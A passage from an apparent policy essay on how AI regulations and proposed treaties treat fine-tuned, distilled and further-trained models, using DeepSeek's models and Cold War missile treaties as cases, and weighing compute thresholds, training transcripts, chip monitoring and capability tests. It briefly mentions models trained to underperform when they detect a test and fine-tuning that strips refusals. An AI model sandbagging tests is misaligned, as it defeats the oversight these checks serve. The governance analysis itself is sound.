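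The fallback limit is strict for an ordinary general-purpose model. A third of 10^23 is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, while a third of Kimi's estimated compute is 1.9 × 10^24, almost 60 times as much. Cursor easily exceeds both. But a company that added 10^23 FLOP to Kimi would become a provider if it knew nothing about the base model's compute, but not if it had a good estimate. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask the original developer for the figure, though not all developers will answer. The American definitions include no such fallback, so a company building on a model whose developer doesn't disclose its compute has to make its own estimate.

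### What distillation costs

A student model can improve greatly with very little of the computing that the law counts. DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-weight Qwen student with about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, one seventeenth of the lower European fallback threshold, and the student became far better at mathematics.

Counting the computing used to write the examples would add surprisingly little. A recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose computing counts. At two operations per weight, generating the 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek's set once takes

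2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

DeepSeek discarded many wrong attempts, so the real figure was higher, but even ten times as much would leave the student far below the fallback. Most of the compute went into making a teacher that could solve the problems, and neither test counts that compute toward the student's total.

If the teacher's computing were added to the student's total, every model trained on a few thousand of Claude's answers would be counted as using all of Claude's computing, and thousands of minor research models would count as frontier models. Dividing the teacher's computing among its students would avoid that, but there is no sensible way to choose the shares. New York's original clause handled the problem better because it depended on whether the student had similar capabilities to the teacher, though a regulator would have needed a test of capabilities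 to apply it.

### How well a compute threshold works

The best argument for these thresholds is that a company can check them before it starts training. It knows roughly how many chips it will run and for how long, but nobody can be sure what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. A compute figure is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, which a developer can lower by testing badly. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's article *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* that companies should find the general-purpose threshold fairly easy to assess.

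The spokesperson also said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that they should not take on all the duties of a provider after making a small change. If every project like Alpaca had to file safety documents, most of those documents would be about harmless models.

Once pretraining is over, though, compute is a poor measure of what a model has gained. When DeepSeek fitted V3.2 with a new attention mechanism, the main stage of training took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP by the six-operations rule and left the model's scores roughly unchanged. DeepSeek used about a hundredth as much compute to train the 32-billion-weight Qwen student, which became much better at mathematics. A regulator ranking the two modifications by compute would rank the attention change higher, even though it improved scores less.

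Some dangerous changes, such as the light fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, take even less compute. Such fine-tuning might meet the EU's broader standard of a significant change in systemic risk, but it would not meet the one-third criterion.

A fixed compute threshold also misses increasingly capable models as training methods improve, as they did between DeepSeek's V3 and V4 lines. Pretraining V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a tenth of California's. Post-training would need to add only about 3 per cent more compute to pass the EU threshold, but more than nine times the pretraining compute to reach California's.

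California's lawmakers acknowledged this weakness in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may require further legislation. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, but the law he signed a year later kept the 10^26 figure.

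Compute therefore works reasonably well for choosing which companies should have safety procedures, but much less well for deciding when a modified model needs a new safety test, because that depends more on what the training was for. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests, as a partial remedy, that lawmakers could put a threshold in the statute and let an agency issue a more technical definition, which it could update without a new law.

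### Bills in Congress

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would have given an agency some of that power. It used California's running total and the same 10^26 threshold. A new Commerce Department official could raise the threshold, and would have to consider doing so at least every two years, but could not lower it. That makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary models will become larger and fall under the law, but not if better training methods make smaller models dangerous.

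The text also distinguished poorly between changes to a model and changes to how people use it. It counted the computing for any "substantial modification", which it defined as a significant change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment. Its examples included releasing the weights and offering customers a new way to fine-tune the model. Both are good reasons to reassess a model, since they let outsiders train it further, but neither adds any training computing to the total. The official would have had 180 days to write clearer criteria.

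The spending test for a "large frontier developer" was set at $1 billion over three years, alongside $50 million in revenue, and the cost of fine-tuning and modifying models would have counted towards it. A company that mostly improves other companies' models could therefore have met the size test, if one of its models also passed 10^26. The July definitions did not cover distilled models. They treated the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident even if it caused no harm, whereas New York's amendment counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

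Congress has mostly treated distillation as an attack on the company that owns the teacher model. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) announces a bill that would help companies and researchers share information about foreign distillation campaigns. The bill aims to stop the copying rather than to regulate the resulting student models.

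Schiff's separate MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If a licensing system of this kind required a new licence for each improved checkpoint, a company like Cursor could not release several a day. If one licence covered all later checkpoints, it might soon cover a much stronger model than the one the regulator had approved.

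The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, comes closest to regulating further training itself. The announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not mention modified or distilled models. But Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them.

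A limit on growth would apply whether a company improved an old checkpoint, distilled its own specialists or started again from scratch, so nobody would need to decide which of these produced a new model. It would require regular and thorough testing, because a company could otherwise appear to stay within the limit by not finding out what its newest model can do. A limit on inputs would be easier to check, but someone would again have to choose which inputs matter. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, longer than DeepSeek took to get from V3-Base to V3.2.

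## Treaty proposals: limits on a model or on its successors

Each government can decide for itself when one of its companies has made a new model, but two rival states signing a treaty would have to agree in advance on what counts as one and then check each other's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missiles in the 1980s, under a treaty that restricted new types but let both sides modernise old ones.

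### The dispute over the SS-25

In June 1979, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II (the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*), a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side to flight-test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. Each side's other intercontinental missiles all had to be of types that had flown by 1 May 1979.

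A missile counted as new if it differed from earlier types in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the load the rocket sends towards its target, made up of the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and aids such as decoys. The one permitted new missile had to keep the same stages and propellant from its first launch, but its size and weight could change until its 25th test or its last test before deployment, whichever came first.

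SALT II also banned one particular missile, the Soviet SS-16. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy it, and not to make its third stage, reentry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle.

The Soviet Union first tested the SS-24 in October 1982 and named it as its one new type. In February 1983 it tested a smaller missile, the SS-25, which carried a single warhead and travelled on a road vehicle. Moscow called the SS-25 a permitted modernisation of an older missile, the SS-13. The State Department rejected this claim because the two missiles had different throw-weights.

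The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) concluded from two years of Soviet tests that the SS-25 was a second new type of missile, which SALT II forbade. It also concluded that the SS-25 would break the rules even if Moscow was right to call it an old type, because its warhead was too light. SALT II required the warhead on an existing type of single-warhead missile to make up at least half of the throw-weight, presumably so that neither side could test one light warhead and add others later. Officials were also told to study whether the SS-25 was consistent with the ban on the SS-16.

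The 5 per cent rule required accurate figures for both the new missile and the old one. A hypothetical new missile with a throw-weight of 540 kilograms would be a legal modernisation if the old one's was 520 kilograms (a difference of 3.8 per cent), but illegal if it was 500 (8 per cent). An error of 20 kilograms in the figure for a missile from the 1960s could therefore determine whether the new one was legal. Yet the data that the two sides exchanged under SALT II covered only the numbers of launchers, bombers and air-launched missiles, and included no weights.

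Each side therefore relied on intercepting telemetry, the measurements that the other side's missiles broadcast during test flights. SALT II allowed encryption of telemetry except where it impeded verification, so the two governments were left to argue about which measurements the other side needed. The White House accused the Soviet Union of deliberately impeding verification by encrypting telemetry from the SS-25. A member of Congress put into the Congressional Record an analysis alleging that Moscow encrypted 95 to 100 per cent of the telemetry from several missiles, including the SS-25.

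The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) was more sceptical. It called Soviet conduct over the SS-25 and encryption an obvious attempt to exploit loopholes, but argued that the United States could prove few, if any, of its charges. The United States had also never ratified SALT II, though both governments had said they would respect it. Because the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, the federation thought the Soviet Union could gain at most a few years' head start on a second missile.

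The SS-25 was in service by October 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said that Washington had long expected this. The treaty gave the Americans grounds to complain but did not stop the Soviets from deploying the missile.

### What START I changed

Under START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, a change in throw-weight alone no longer made a missile new. The throw-weight had to rise by at least 21 per cent and the length of the first stage had to change by at least 5 per cent. Some other changes, such as a different number of stages, were still enough by themselves. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, START I banned the encryption of telemetry, with limited exemptions. It also restricted recording measurements on board and recovering them later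 instead of broadcasting them.

START I also had rules based on what a missile could carry. Under the State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol*, the heaviest load shown in tests of a new intercontinental missile had to be at least as much as the missile could carry 11,000 kilometres, so a state could not test it with a light load and then declare a low figure. Another rule set a minimum warhead count for some new missiles by dividing 40 per cent of their throw-weight by the weight of one warhead. For example, a single-warhead missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a 90-kilogram warhead would have counted as carrying at least four warheads, because 400 divided by 90 is 4.4.

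These rules worked because a missile's size and weight limit what it can do. An AI model's visible features indicate much less about what it can do. R1 has as many weights as DeepSeek-V3-Base, arranged in the same layers, but it is far better at mathematics. Under a rule based on size and design, R1 would have counted as an existing type, while V3.2 might have counted as a new one because of its altered attention mechanism, which hardly affected its scores.

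Model testing is also much harder to observe. A missile has to be tested in flight, usually many times over several years, and other countries can watch. A developer can test a model millions of times inside a data centre without sending any signal outside. Models are easier to reproduce too, since anyone with a model's files can copy them, while a state that wants another hundred missiles needs a factory.

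### How to check a training history

The closest equivalent of telemetry for an AI model is a record of its training. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check rules on large training runs using two kinds of record. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, or a short digital fingerprint of it. The developer would keep a training transcript, containing the code, data, settings and checkpoints that someone would need to repeat the run. A check would work roughly like this:

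1. An inspector picks some chips at random and reads the fingerprints they have saved.
2. The developer shows which declared training run each fingerprint belongs to and provides the transcript.
3. A secure computer loads one of the saved checkpoints, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The results may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. The inspector therefore has to allow a margin of error, and a developer may try to hide cheating within it. The check takes fairly little computing, though. If the transcript divides a run into 1,000 equal stretches, repeating five of them takes 0.5 per cent of the computing used for the original run.

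A valid transcript shows how the developer made one model, but it cannot show that nobody trained another model from the same checkpoint. For example, DeepSeek could have provided an honest transcript of V3 without disclosing R1-Zero. Inspectors would also need to know what all the other chips were doing.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors check parts of the register, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Inspectors can also repeat some of the work, as Shavit suggested, but this requires a computer that both governments trust not to leak the developer's code and data. Scher and Thiergart consider such a computer difficult to arrange.

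They also propose slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text, but not the much larger stream of data that chips exchange during a big pretraining run.

That would do less to prevent further training. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took 5,000 chip-hours, which 128 chips could supply in 39 hours. The same chips could supply R1's 147,000 chip-hours in 48 days, assuming that the model fitted in their memory during training. Several groups could share the work of reinforcement learning (RL), since most of it is generating text, and Cursor needed to send only a few gigabytes to update the weights after each step. Scher and Thiergart chose to focus on pretraining and acknowledge that later agreements may need to cover post-training.

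*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with successors. It considers a rule under which a state must stop developing a model that poses unmanageable risks. If the state trains the model further, the paper treats the result as a new model with higher performance and a suspect training history. Inspectors would need only to find that the new model's transcript began with the halted checkpoint, without deciding whether the two models differ by 5 per cent or any other amount.

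To check such rules, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. States could start using the last three fairly soon. The technical methods could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress on them.

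All of this is for large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. They mostly exclude smaller uses, partly because checking them would intrude on ordinary computer owners. Within a large run, their methods should be able to verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. That is a serious gap for a ban on successors, because post-training can be a tiny part of a model's training, as it was for V3.

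### A draft with separate limits for post-training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted an agreement that sets a specific limit on further training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general AI. They believe that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

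The draft contains three thresholds, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses:

- States must prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- They must prohibit any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP.
- Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement's technical body can then monitor the run and order a pause.

The draft agreement counts any further training of a model made before it as post-training, even if it is continued pretraining. Scher and colleagues explain that 50 to 100 existing models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models' weights are public, so no agreement could stop people from using them, but it might stop people from changing them much. The draft therefore limits only the successors of existing models.

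The table applies these thresholds to DeepSeek's past work, as if the agreement had come into force just after the company made V3-Base. The estimates use the operation counts from earlier sections.

| Further training | FLOP | Effect on scores | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling R1's solutions into a 32-billion-weight Qwen model | 2 × 10^21 | Much better at mathematics | No approval needed |
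| R1-Zero's RL | 2 × 10^22 | AIME score up from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent | Needs approval |
| V3.1's extra pretraining | 1.9 × 10^23 | Unknown by itself | Prohibited |
| V3.2's new attention, main stage | 2.1 × 10^23 | Roughly unchanged | Prohibited |

The draft would have prohibited the change that made V3.2 cheaper to run, while the two runs with the clearest gains would have stayed below the limit. Inspectors could still have refused to approve R1-Zero, because runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and a new form of RL might not have been on it. The list and the draft's ban on much AI research are important because compute limits alone would allow a great deal of post-training.

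Another weakness is that the limits apply to each run, with no running total. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would together use 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the post-training limit. Inspectors would have to approve each one and could refuse. But a developer could make a hundred runs just below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Inspectors might argue that a series of runs on one model counts as a single run, but the draft's definition of a training run does not settle this. A running total like California's would close the gap.

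Scher and colleagues would also require states to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared and monitored facility. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, an unmonitored set of 16, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, but reaching the general training limit of 10^24 would be impractical.

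Memory limits would make this harder with the largest models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, but the optimiser state for DeepSeek-V3 takes up more than 5,000. Someone with 16 chips could train a smaller model in full, or use a lighter method such as LoRA on V3.

The limits would also become looser over time if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP would achieve what took 10^23 FLOP at the start. The estimate is for training in general, and post-training may improve faster or slower. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change longer requires approval from the agreement's council, which initially consists of the United States and China. *Keep the Future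 Human* (2023) similarly proposes an international agency that could lower a compute limit to offset better algorithms. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is another draft that proposes a worldwide cap, and it borrows from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

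### Four things an agreement could limit

An agreement could limit a model's tested abilities, the total compute used across its lineage, each further training run, or who may hold copies of the weights and where.

| Object of the rule | What a state declares | What inspectors can check | What escapes | Cost in intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested abilities | Each powerful model and its test results | Whether the model they test is the one in use | Hidden models, poor testing, later training | Outsiders run tests on secret weights |
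| Total compute along a lineage | Each model's parent and the compute used at every stage | Transcripts back to the first model | Distillation, and cheap training with large effects | Access to the records of every ancestor |
| Each further training run | Code, data and expected compute | Repeated parts of the run, and unexplained chip-hours | Small runs and hidden chips | Access to training data and methods |
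| Custody of the weights | Every copy and its location | Encryption, seals and outgoing data | Copies made earlier, and distillation | Constant monitoring of data centres |

The most direct rule would limit a model's tested abilities, because the other side is worried about what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of a chip that would keep the weights secret from the inspectors and the test questions secret from the developer. The chip could also confirm that the tested weights match those the developer uses elsewhere. However, the security of existing chips may not withstand a determined state, and a developer could train its model to do badly when it detects a test.

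A more basic problem is that a test result holds only until someone trains the model again. One remedy, modelled on START I, is to judge a model by what it could easily become. Inspectors could fine-tune a copy before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and apply the limit to the stronger version. But few governments would welcome a rival's inspectors making a more dangerous version of their country's best model inside its own data centre.

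A cap on total compute along a lineage would stop developers from dividing a long training run into small steps, but the cap is hard to set. DeepSeek's V3-Base already exceeds 10^24 FLOP, so a cap at that level would prohibit any further training, including a few hours of work to correct a safety fault. If the cap were 10^25, DeepSeek could have made R1, V3.1 and V3.2 without coming close to it. The rule would also encourage developers to lie about a model's parent. Provenance tests could expose such a lie if inspectors had both sets of weights, but they would not detect distillation.

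A treaty that limits each training run doesn't have to determine which model another descends from. Inspectors would treat a run the same way whether it started from V3-Base, a Qwen model or random weights, so the limits would also cover a student trained on another model's outputs. The drawback is that inspectors need access to the developer's most valuable secrets. MIRI's draft requires a state to report all the training code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP and to give inspectors supervised access to the data. The draft forbids inspectors from taking any data away, but they could still remember a useful method.

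Controls on custody of the weights would aim to prevent unauthorised training. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could encrypt every copy of the weights so that only approved chips could read them. Two of their six methods, features inside chips and devices that read traffic between chips, might then show where all the copies were and how they were being used, even at small scale. Inspectors could do this without understanding the training data, but they would need constant access to the hardware.

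It is also easier to stop a model's weights from leaving a data centre than to stop text it has generated, which could be used to train another model. DeepSeek-V3's files take up roughly 700 gigabytes, while the 4.3 billion tokens of solutions and other text used to train R1 would take up about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per token. If someone could send 10 gigabytes a day out of a data centre, the weights would take ten weeks and that much text would take two days. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with V3-Base, no one can control who holds them.

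### R1 and a run on 2,000 chips

The lower end of large-scale computing, as Baker and colleagues define it, would be something like 2,000 chips working for two months:

2,000 × 24 × 60 = 2.88 million chip-hours.

All the declared work on R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.1 per cent of the threshold. The same 2,000 chips could have done it in about three days. Even V3's pretraining, at 2.664 million chip-hours, falls just below the threshold. Baker and colleagues add that monitoring may be practical only for much larger operations, with hundreds of thousands of chips, which would leave V3 far out of scope as well.

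The table shows what inspectors would probably notice under each rule if DeepSeek had started either project from V3-Base. The run on 2,000 chips would use about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP if it were as efficient as V3's pretraining.

| Rule | 2,000 chips for two months | R1-Zero and R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on large-scale computing | At the lower edge of what they cover | Too small |
| MIRI's limits on each run | Prohibited | R1-Zero needs approval, the rest may not |
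| MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips | Must use a monitored site | Must use a monitored site |
| Total compute along the lineage | More than doubles V3's total | Adds less than 6 per cent |
| Tested abilities | Noticed if scores rise | Noticed if inspectors test the new model |
| Custody of the weights | Noticed if chip use is monitored | Noticed if chip use is monitored |

The entry for MIRI's limits on R1 depends on a rough estimate. R1-Zero's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP assumes that its attempts averaged 10,000 tokens. At half that length, the run would fall just below the threshold for approval. The fine-tuning and RL that produced R1 took 41,000 chip-hours. At R1-Zero's rate of compute per chip-hour, that would be about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the threshold even if DeepSeek had done it all in one run. The limit on unmonitored chips is much harder to avoid, because R1-Zero ran on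 512 chips at once. On 16 chips, the whole project would have taken more than a year, even if the model had fitted in their memory.

Random checks would also catch the larger run more easily. Suppose that a country has 100,000 declared chips and that inspectors ask it to account for chip-hours picked at random over the two months. If a secret run uses a share f of all the hours, then n picks will include at least one of its hours with probability

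1 − (1 − f)^n.

The run on 2,000 chips uses 2 per cent of the hours, so inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it with 150 picks. A project the size of R1 uses only 0.1 per cent, which lowers that chance to 14 per cent. Inspectors would need about 2,900 picks to reach 95 per cent, and each additional pick would mean examining more of the country's legitimate work.

Capability tests would show the gain from R1's training most clearly, but the inspectors would have to return quickly. If they had tested V3-Base when DeepSeek published it in December 2024 and returned three months later, R1 would already have been public for about two months.
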